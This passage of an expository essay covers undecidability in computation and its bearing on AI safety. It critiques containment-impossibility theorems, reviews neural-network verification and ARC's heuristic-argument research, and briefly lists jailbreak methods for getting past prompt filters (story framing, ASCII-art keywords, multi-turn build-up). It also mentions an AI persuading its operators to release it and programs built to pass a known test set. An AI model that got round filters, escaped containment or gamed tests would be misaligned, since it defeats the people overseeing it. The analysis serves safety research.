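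Chaos therefore limits prediction because the forecaster doesn't know the starting state exactly, and better measurements always extend the forecast a little. For the undecidable grids, the forecaster already knows the exact interactions and has nothing left to measure.

### Moore's map and the effect of noise

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a system as simple as a point jumping around in a square can have both kinds of unpredictability. The trick is to store a Turing machine's tape in the point's two coordinates. Let the binary digits of y be the symbols from the scanned square rightward, and let the digits of x be the symbols to its left, nearest first. If the machine reads a, writes b and moves right, the new coordinates are

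$$x'=\frac{x+b}{2},\qquad y'=2y-a.$$

The second formula is the doubling map, where a is the digit that drops out. The first puts the new symbol at the front of x. A move to the left works the other way round. Each state of the machine has its own square, and these squares are shrunk to fit inside one large square. The machine halts if and only if the point ever lands in the square for the halting state.

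For the two-state machine that prints 010101, x goes through 0, 1/2, 1/4, 5/8 and 5/16, and soon alternates between values close to 1/3 and 2/3. With a universal machine, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the point will ever reach the halting square. The starting coordinates have finitely many binary digits, so the forecaster knows them exactly. According to Tachikawa, Moore also outlined, though not very precisely, a landscape of forces that would make a moving particle follow such a map. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* describes later constructions that use steady fluid flows.

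Noise ruins this. The digits of y store the tape to the right of the head, with cells farther from the head in later digits. A disturbance of one part in a million randomises every digit after about the twentieth, so the machine is reading noise after about twenty moves to the right.

Suppose that after each step fresh coin tosses replace all digits of x and y beyond the kth. The probabilities of what happens next then depend only on the machine's state and the first k digits of each coordinate. A machine with s states has $s\cdot4^k$ such combinations, and the probability of moving from any one to any other is known, so the chance of ever reaching the halting square can be found by solving a finite set of linear equations. Noise makes individual runs harder to predict, but it turns an undecidable question into a decidable one about probabilities. The calculation can still take a lot of computing,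 since five states and 20 digits already give more than five trillion combinations.

This argument works because Moore's system packs the whole tape into two numbers. An ordinary computer stores each binary digit in its own component and can correct errors, so it can carry out long computations despite a little noise.

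## Programs that fail on rare inputs, and the claim that AI alignment is undecidable

A program can pass thousands of tests before a mistake in it shows up. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Wolfram looked for the simplest examples. He studied Turing machines that appear to add 1 to a number. Each machine starts on the last digit of a number n written in binary and stops when its head moves to the right of its starting square. Its output is the number then on the tape.

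### Machines that almost compute n + 1

One three-state machine gives the right answer for every n from 0 to 6, but for 7 it gives 9. It fails again at 15, 23 and every other number whose binary form ends in 111. On these inputs, the head makes extra moves on its way back to the right and writes wrong digits. Another three-state machine works up to 14 but gives 20 for 15. A four-state machine works up to 62 but gives 72 for 63.

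Many machines of these sizes make no mistakes. Wolfram counts 8,934 correct ones with three states and more than nine million with four. Only 17 correct machines have two states, and he used a theorem-proving program to generate proofs that these work for every n. The machine below, which starts in state A, is a simple example.

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 0, go left, stay in A |
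| B | write 0, go right, stay in B | write 1, go right, stay in B |

In binary, every number ends in some number of 1s, possibly none, with a 0 in front of them. (Blank squares count as 0s.) To add 1, the machine has to change that 0 to 1 and the 1s after it to 0s, as in 0111 + 1 = 1000. A proof by induction shows that it always does:

1. If the number ends in 0, the machine changes the 0 to 1 and moves right in state B, past its starting square. The answer is correct.
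2. Suppose that the machine correctly handles every number ending in m 1s and always leaves to the right in state B. Give it a number ending in m + 1 of them. It changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, still in state A. It now stands at the end of a number with m 1s, which it handles correctly by assumption. It comes back in state B, passes over the last 0 without changing it, and stops.

Step 1 covers numbers that end in no 1s. Step 2 extends this to numbers that end in one 1, then two, and so on. No such proof is possible for the machine that fails at 7, because the step from two 1s to three is false.

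### How much testing can establish

The result of a test depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Someone who tries only 0 to 6 will find nothing wrong with the machine that fails at 7. But this machine fails on one number in eight, so the chance that it passes on 100 large numbers chosen at random is only $0.875^{100}$, about one in 600,000. If a program fails on only one of the $2^{64}$ possible 64-bit inputs, even a billion random tests have only about one chance in 18 billion of finding that input.

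In general, if a program fails on a share p of inputs, N independent random tests all succeed with probability

$$(1-p)^N.$$

A program that fails on more than 0.1% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests on randomly drawn inputs. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. It can't show that the program never fails.

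One might hope to find a number of tests that is always enough for machines of a given size. For machines with s states, Wolfram found that the largest input at which one first fails is

$$2^{2(s-1)}-1$$

for s = 2, 3 and 4, which gives 3, 15 and 63. This pattern can't continue forever, and no other formula can give a safe number of tests for every s. Take any Turing machine M, and build a machine that adds 1 to n unless M halts within n steps, in which case it prints 0. If M ever halts, the new machine eventually fails. A safe number of tests would therefore reveal whether M ever halts, and no algorithm can do that for every M.

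Irregular behaviour doesn't always prevent a proof. Wolfram also examined cellular automata that should turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. One of them succeeds for every n up to 100,000, but he has no proof that it always will. He did find a short argument that another, similarly irregular one always succeeds. The edge of its pattern never moves outward, and the cells inside follow the elementary Rule 122. A Rule 122 pattern never dies out, so the edge must keep moving inward until the pattern settles at the right width.

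### Verified software

Wolfram nevertheless concludes that a complete proof of correctness is "essentially incompatible" with a program doing anything "computationally significant". He asks why you would run a program if you could foresee everything it will do.

A proof of correctness doesn't usually let you predict the output, though. You can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, but you still have to run it to sort a particular list. A universal machine, which can carry out every computation, is an even clearer counterexample. You can prove by induction that it imitates every machine correctly, because each cycle looks up the right rule and applies it, but the proof doesn't show whether the imitated machine will halt. Wolfram's claim is true only if a complete proof has to settle every question about a program's behaviour. Users normally want proofs of particular properties,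 and Wolfram grants that these can exist.

Such proofs exist for software that people use. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, have a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. On some processors, the proof extends to the binary code that the processor runs. The proof rules out whole types of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. According to Lin's notes on the project, the proof took about 11 person-years and 200,000 lines, while writing the program in C took 2.2 person-years.

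The guarantee also depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes as the places where faults can still occur. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof assumes that the hardware works and that about 600 lines of low-level code are correct. It also does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn secrets by measuring how long another takes.

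CompCert allows a direct comparison of proof and testing. It is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine code, and most of it has a machine-checked proof. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs. In three years its developers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. This included CompCert, but its wrong code came from parts that the proof didn't cover. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes their later result that Csmith had found no wrong code from CompCert's early-2011 development version after about six years of processor time. In *Trust, But Verify*, John Regehr welcomed such proofs but still wanted an independent check that the code works as advertised.

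### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. Computing n + 1 is a semantic property, but having at most 100 states is not, since two machines of different sizes can compute the same function. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property is semantic and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

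For the property of computing n + 1, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Build a program P that receives a number n, runs M on w, ignores the result, and then outputs n + 1.
3. If M halts on w, P computes n + 1 for every n. If M doesn't halt, P never outputs anything.
4. A checker that could decide whether P computes n + 1 would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

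The same construction works for other properties. If programs that never output anything lack the property, we replace "outputs n + 1" with the behaviour of some program that has it. If programs that never output anything have the property, we use the behaviour of a program that lacks it and swap the checker's yes and no answers.

As with the halting problem, the theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. People can still prove a semantic property of a particular program, as Wolfram did for 17 machines and the developers of seL4 did for their kernel.

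### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers or users intend. An AI system is a program, so if alignment is a semantic property, Rice's theorem seems to show that no algorithm can test for it. Several papers make similar arguments.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers whether a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human could be contained, meaning stopped whenever it would harm people and otherwise left to act. Containment requires a checker that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will cause harm. The paper proves that no such checker exists. Given any Turing machine, one can write a program that runs the machine in isolation and then, if it halts, does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly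 if the machine halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the checker must never reject a harmless program. A cautious checker could reject every program that contains the harmful instruction, even if that instruction would never run. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would catch every harmful one of this type. For real AI systems, the question is whether a cautious checker could approve anything useful.

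Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification would work for a superintelligence. They argue that it works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would use a language that can express any algorithm and would take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a serious obstacle, since seL4 is written in C, which can also express any algorithm, but describing the world is a bigger one. The specification of seL4 refers to memory and hardware, whereas a specification of harm would have to describe people and everything that can happen to them, and nobody knows how to write it. The theorem doesn't address this difficulty, because it assumes that harm has already been defined.

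Although the theorem concerns all programs, checking even one program can be undecidable. If that program is universal, each possible input raises a separate question, and together these questions can be undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could imitate a universal machine. An AI assistant that runs any code it receives would be an everyday example of such a program.

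seL4 shows why this doesn't make containment impossible. It also runs arbitrary programs, and no algorithm can decide in general what they will do. Its developers can nevertheless prove that it enforces strong security boundaries between them. A program can't read or change memory that it has no permission to use, whatever it computes. The proof works without predicting the contained program at all. Of course, it covers only what the kernel controls. It offers no protection if a contained AI persuades its operators to let it out.

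The Max Planck Society presented the theorem to the public under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which claims much more than Alfonseca and colleagues proved. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on making future AI systems safe. Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys many such theorems and concludes that those based on the limits of deduction rule out "100%-guarantees for security". That is right for arbitrary systems, but if a system is designed to allow proofs about it, a stated property can be guaranteed under stated assumptions.

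Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputed that Rice's theorem can settle such questions in general. There is good reason for doubt, because harm doesn't depend on a program's outputs alone. The same motor commands can be harmless in a simulator and deadly in a car. Intelligence also seems to depend on speed, and a program that takes a billion years to choose a chess move can compute the same function as one that takes a second.

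### A Gödelian argument about forbidden prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, used a version of Gödel's theorem instead. A chatbot provider usually has a policy about which prompts the system should refuse, and filters meant to enforce it. Vassilev concluded that any set of filters will let some forbidden prompts through.

His proof adapts a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string:

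1. Choose a large number n, and write a program that searches through all proofs for one that some forbidden prompt x can't be printed by any program of n bits or fewer. If the search succeeds, the program prints x.
2. The program has to contain the number n, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. For n equal to a million this is 20 bits. The rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large enough n the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
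3. If it ever printed a prompt x, a short program would have printed something that provably no short program can print. So if the proofs are reliable, the search never succeeds.
4. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits. Some forbidden prompts therefore do require longer programs, although no proof can establish this for any of them.

The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, but a filter has to decide whether the policy forbids the prompt. The search in step 1 goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which works only if a program can identify them. For example, Vassilev's theorem applies to a policy that forbids every prompt longer than ten characters, yet a filter that counts characters enforces that policy perfectly.

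Vassilev extended the theorem to prompts of limited length, but one case of that proof also fails. In that case, the statement that is supposed to be true but unprovable is actually false, and he counts the theorem as satisfied because nobody can prove a false statement.

His examples of attacks are a good reason to expect that current filters will fail on some prompts, and they are better evidence for this than his theorem. People have got past filters by putting a request inside a story, drawing key words as pictures made of text characters, and leading up to the request over several turns. He also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. His advice to keep searching for prompts that get past the filters, and to keep updating the filters, doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

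Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, drew the broader conclusion from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave irreducibly and unpredictably. However, undecidability alone does not imply irreducibility, because the universal machine with a growing delay has a shortcut.

### Finite systems and Trakhtenbrot's theorem

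Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they are finite. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tried to cover this case with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a set of people and a list of who knows whom. A computer can check whether a sentence of standard first-order logic is true in a given finite structure by going through the objects. But no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

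An algorithm that could decide whether any given sentence is true in all finite structures would also solve the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence that is true only of structures containing a complete record of a run in which M follows its rules and halts. Such a record is finite, so the sentence is true in some finite structure if M halts and in none if it doesn't. Its negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

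Gumbau Mezquita concluded that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He granted that certifying any one fixed finite system is decidable, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply to it, but he argued that an AI able to modify itself might turn into any of these configurations. If the AI's memory has an upper limit, however, only finitely many configurations are possible, and the question is decidable again. Even without a limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. A particular claim about all sizes may still be easy to prove, such as the claim that the two-state machine correctly adds 1 to numbers of any length.

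He also applied Rice's theorem to self-modification. For certain modification rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve a given safety property. He inferred that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that version t of a program receives a whole number n and outputs 2n + 2t. Each version behaves differently, but every output of every version is even. The same modification rule might make some other starting program output odd numbers, but that wouldn't affect the proof that this program's outputs are always even.

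A simple program could supervise an AI if the AI had to supply a proof that each action is safe, because checking a proof requires much less ability than finding one. Coq, for example, checked the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value, though it could never have found that proof by itself. This answers Gumbau Mezquita's argument against using a second AI as the supervisor, which was that any adequate supervisor would have to be an AGI itself and would then need its own supervisor. However, as Gumbau Mezquita noted, an AI that had to supply proofs couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

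His result about testing is sound. A programmer who knows which finite set of inputs a tester will use can write a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Unannounced random tests reduce this problem but can still miss rare failures. Proofs avoid the problem because they take account of how the program works.

### Programs designed to be checkable

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accepted that no algorithm can check every possible AI system and proposed building systems that an algorithm can check. An ordinary neural network makes a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs have L bits, one could run the network on all $2^L$ of them and use a second program, the judge, to decide whether each output is acceptable. Whether the network's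 outputs are all acceptable is therefore decidable, but the search is intractable for all but very short inputs.

They prefer a design that makes this search unnecessary. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output leaving the system passes the judge. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and writing a judge that captures what people want is the same unsolved problem as defining harm.

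Ensuring that a system always halts does not make its other properties decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues claim. For example, a program can receive a number n and check whether the nth even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. It halts for every n, but whether it always answers "yes" is Goldbach's conjecture. More generally, a program can run any Turing machine for n steps and give a bad output if the machine halts within them. Each run of the program ends, but no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it will ever give a bad output. Melo and colleagues' neural networks can be checked because they always halt and their inputs have a limited length.

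### Language models as finite-state machines

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on its context, which contains the prompt and recent text up to a maximum length. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that such a model is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no tape. The proof assumes that the model always chooses the same token for the same context.

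The contents of the context serve as the state. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of one million, the number of states is

$$\left(10^5\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}=10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

A model that keeps writing without new input must eventually repeat itself, like the 300-cell automaton. It is therefore decidable whether the model will ever write a particular sentence in response to a given prompt. It is also decidable whether some prompt that fits in the context would lead it to write that sentence, because one could try them all. If the model chooses tokens at random with known probabilities, one can calculate the chance of a given sentence from a finite set of equations, as in the noisy version of Moore's map.

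None of these calculations is feasible by brute force. There are $10^{100}$ prompts of only 20 tokens, and Vassilev makes the same point about testing every prompt that fits in a context. The limit is intractability, which, unlike undecidability, does not rule out a faster method for a particular model. A proof can cover many inputs at once, as researchers have shown for small trained networks.

### Adding external memory

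Many AI agents consist of a language model that runs in a loop and stores notes outside its context. Viriyasuthee proved that a system with a finite context can imitate any Turing machine if it has unlimited external memory that it can freely rewrite. In the proof, each note stores one square of the machine's tape. The system reads a note and its neighbours, updates the note and moves to the next one, following the machine's table of rules.

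In that case, even for a single agent that can follow the instructions of any Turing machine, no algorithm can decide for every starting content of the memory whether the agent will halt. Melo and colleagues note that a model that always halts may run forever once someone puts it in a loop. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

Unlimited memory has this effect only if the agent can use it freely. Some agents divide a task into subtasks, finish the latest one and then return to the task it came from. Their memory works like a stack of plates, where only the top plate is within reach. Viriyasuthee classifies ReAct, a common design that alternates between reasoning and using tools, as an agent of this type. Computer scientists call the corresponding machines pushdown automata, and an algorithm can decide whether such a machine will halt on a given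 input, however high its stack grows. An agent that can also edit files in any order is not limited to the top of the stack.

Any real agent has finite memory, so these questions are decidable for it in principle. But a one-terabyte disk alone has about $10^{2{,}400{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and an agent with internet access may be able to obtain more storage. Limiting the question to a fixed number of steps is more practical. You can find out what the agent does in its first thousand steps from a given start by running it in a copy of its surroundings, if you can build one. You still won't know what it would do on step 1,001 or from a different start.

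## Small neural networks: proofs and explanations of what they do

A language model has too many possible inputs to test, but some trained networks are small enough for people to prove facts about their behavior on every input. Researchers can use these networks to study whether a proof that a network works also explains why it works.

### The cost of an exact check

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification problem is to determine, given a range for each input, whether any combination of inputs within those ranges produces a forbidden output.

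This question is decidable, although the ranges contain infinitely many numbers. Every ReLU is either active, and passes on its sum, or inactive, and outputs 0. Once you fix which ones are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and you can use a standard method called linear programming to quickly check whether that formula allows a forbidden output. But 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive, as many as the 300-cell automaton has states.

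*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is an input that produces a forbidden output. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time. Correct "no" answers probably don't all have short certificates either. If they did, the same would be true of every problem in NP, a claim known as NP = coNP that most experts think is false.

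A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Let a, b and c be 1 if true and 0 if false, and take the condition "a or not b or c". It fails only if a and c are 0 and b is 1, so

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c)$$

is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per condition, a network can count the failures. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which, for a between 0 and 1, is zero only at the two ends. The network therefore has an input for which both totals are zero exactly if the puzzle has a solution, and finding solutions to such puzzles is NP-complete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode puzzles in this way, half of them solvable.

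As with undecidability, the result is about the whole family of questions, and many networks are easier to verify. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a crude upper bound of 2. Splitting the problem into two cases gives the proof. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x. If the first unit is inactive, the total is −x. Neither total exceeds 1. In an approach called branch and bound, verification programs compute crude bounds and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that Reluplex, which delays splits as long as possible, can still face exponentially many in the worst case.

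### What verification programs can handle

Researchers hold a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 programs. One long-standing test uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking one property of one network originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

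The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. But the task is only to determine whether slight changes to the pixels of one particular picture can change the network's answer, so a proof for one picture doesn't cover another. The competition also included proofs about every possible input, for control systems with two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

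Even local questions can be too hard. Konstantin Kaulen ran the program that won the 2026 competition on six image classifiers that had been trained to make verification easier. The program had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions and left 2,994 unanswered. Of two networks trained for the same task, the wider one classified more ordinary images correctly (85.4%, compared with 83.5%), but the program left more than twice as many questions about it unanswered.

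Verification programs also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 programs, including one from the winner and 94 from the program in fourth place. The organisers want every claim that a network is safe to eventually come with a proof that a separate program can check.

Such a proof would be a long list of cases with a bound for each. It would settle the question without giving anyone much idea of how the network works. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) makes a similar distinction for mathematics. If Goldbach's conjecture failed at some enormous even number, going through all the smaller primes would prove that it failed there, but few mathematicians would call the list a good reason.

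### Shorter proofs from an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of how a small neural network works into proofs of its performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

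The explanation is short. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each of the four numbers a share of attention and mixes what it reads from them in those proportions. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. The network then mostly copies what it attends to. If the input is 10, 50, 52 and 30, then 52 gets almost twelve times as much attention as 50, and 10 and 30 get almost none. Even if the other three numbers were all 51, the 52 would get slightly more than half of the attention.

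To turn this into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed accuracy from a network's weights. A general argument shows that, for any network of this design, the result is never higher than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that the program carries out. They tried 102 strategies, among them these:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
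|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the smaller numbers in the first three places are all equal, it is also right when they differ, because the result for a mixture lies between the results for its parts. The program only has to consider three values at a time (the largest number, the last one and one other), so the number of cases is on the order of 64 cubed. This proof is about four million times shorter than one that runs every input.

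The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. In general, a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible, so an explanation that misses something important leads to a weak guarantee.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting how many numbers you still need to describe a network's behaviour fully if you accept a proof's assumptions about its structure. The brute-force proof runs every input and assumes nothing, so you need 64 output scores for each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ and the best sub-cubic proof about $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs therefore go with better understanding, though most of this pattern comes from the large differences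 between the brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic types. Among the sub-cubic proofs, one version leaves half as many numbers unexplained as another but takes about twice as many operations. People also designed the short proofs around the explanation, so we should expect those proofs to use more of it.

The evidence about accuracy is more independent. Many of the sub-cubic proofs simplify the attention mechanism to a single pattern, in which only a number's size matters. The same proof strategy tended to give a better guarantee for those of the 151 networks where this simplification was more accurate, although the scatter was large.

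The work has not shown that the method can handle larger networks. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they understood least, and the proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade explanations, because an explanation has to be both accurate and simple to yield a short proof with a good guarantee. It also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

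The most serious obstacle is noise. Part of the attention mechanism is a product of four matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product has only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, which takes less computation, they had to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way, and the guarantee became worthless. The errors mostly didn't combine that way, but the researchers had no short explanation of why.

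### Estimates that assume independence

One way around this is to give up certainty. If each of 100 errors can be +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the total is usually around 10 in either direction. Independence may be impossible to prove, but it is a sensible assumption until somebody finds a reason against it.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this type of reasoning a heuristic argument. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center, a research group that also funded the work of Gross and colleagues. A classic example is to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13:

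1. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one n in $(\ln x)^2$ would start a pair. This gives about 6,250 pairs below a million.
2. There is a reason against independence. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time. This doubles the estimate.
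3. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it down again. Together, all the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives 8,250 pairs.

The actual number is 8,169. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be overturned by a further argument. The estimate that Antihydra almost certainly never halts is also heuristic and would change if somebody found a pattern in the parities. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes such arguments and returns an estimate, but nobody has found one that accepts all the good arguments without accepting spurious ones.

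Heuristic arguments also differ from sampling. Suppose you want to know what share of the numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. You check 1,000 at random, and 530 do. A sampler would estimate 53%. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an estimate that counts the checked numbers as they are and presumes an even split among the rest, which gives about 50.000003%. The difference matters if an AI system might behave well on every tested input and badly on others. A sampler assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones, whereas a heuristic argument has to start from the network's weights.

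*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any input. The method calculates how the mean, spread and finer features of the signals change from layer to layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage was greater for rare outputs, which rarely appear in samples.

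Training makes the problem much harder because it creates dependencies between the weights that the estimate must account for. The random networks have almost 200,000 weights between their hidden layers alone, yet the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching sampling on one trained network with 432 parameters would be a "major research breakthrough".

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

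The Alignment Research Center assumes in its approach that when a network does something a simple estimate would not predict, there is a reason that somebody could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect there to be a reason. In 2025 Eric Neyman stated a restricted version as a precise conjecture in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

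It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates in which no gate loses information, so the input can always be recovered from the output. A reversible circuit C that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

A random circuit should almost never have this property. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of ending in n zeros too, so the chance that none does is

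$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 20, about a million inputs should break the rule, and the chance that none does is around $10^{-455{,}391}$. Neyman's random circuits have $n^2$ layers of n gates, where each gate is a random reversible function of three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits, so we shouldn't expect any of them to have property P by chance.

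Some circuits have it anyway. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that a short text can point it out. Precisely, it claims that there is a checking program V, which runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
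- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice doesn't have to prove that C has property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. By the same calculation, it has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits do have P and may have no other structure, so V probably has to accept this description for all of them, even though most lack P.

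The second condition must allow exceptions. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. For any logic puzzle, one can build a reversible circuit that keeps the last n bits unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and flips them all otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly if the puzzle has no solution, so V would provide short certificates that puzzles are unsolvable. Neyman and his colleagues don't believe that such certificates always exist. If they are right, some circuits have property P without having a short proof of it, but if the conjecture is also true, even these circuits have a short reason for having the property.

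### Evidence for and against the conjecture

The main argument for the conjecture is the intuition behind Gowers's principle. In an online discussion, *a computational no coincidence principle*, researchers from the center add that they looked at small circuits with property P and found an obvious reason for it in each. They also proved a similar statement about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. If a graph has far more triangles than a random one would, there is always a short text that reveals this to a very fast checker. But they found the proof too easy to be good evidence about circuits, and small circuits may be too small to have P for a subtle reason.

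Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One objection draws on Wolfram's computational irreducibility. Some facts about simple programs seem to have no explanation shorter than running the program, and the same might be true of circuits. The researchers reply that facts of this kind usually aren't surprising. Among 1,024 automata that each have a 1% chance of stopping after exactly 100 steps, about ten will do so by chance, and this needs no further explanation. Property P is so improbable that even a search through every circuit shouldn't find one that has it by luck. This reply explains the automata but doesn't settle the objection, because the probability is calculated by treating circuits as random, and the question is whether a circuit can depart from randomness without any recognisable structure.

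Cryptography gives another reason to doubt the conjecture. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its text than from its outputs. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore how to do this with reversible circuits. If someone scrambled the circuit that flips every bit, the result would have property P but look random. The conjecture could still be true, since the advice could consist of the original circuit and a record of the scrambling, which V could repeat. But the example shows that a short reason can exist without anyone being able to find it, which is why the Alignment Research Center hopes to record structure while a network is being trained instead of searching for it afterwards.

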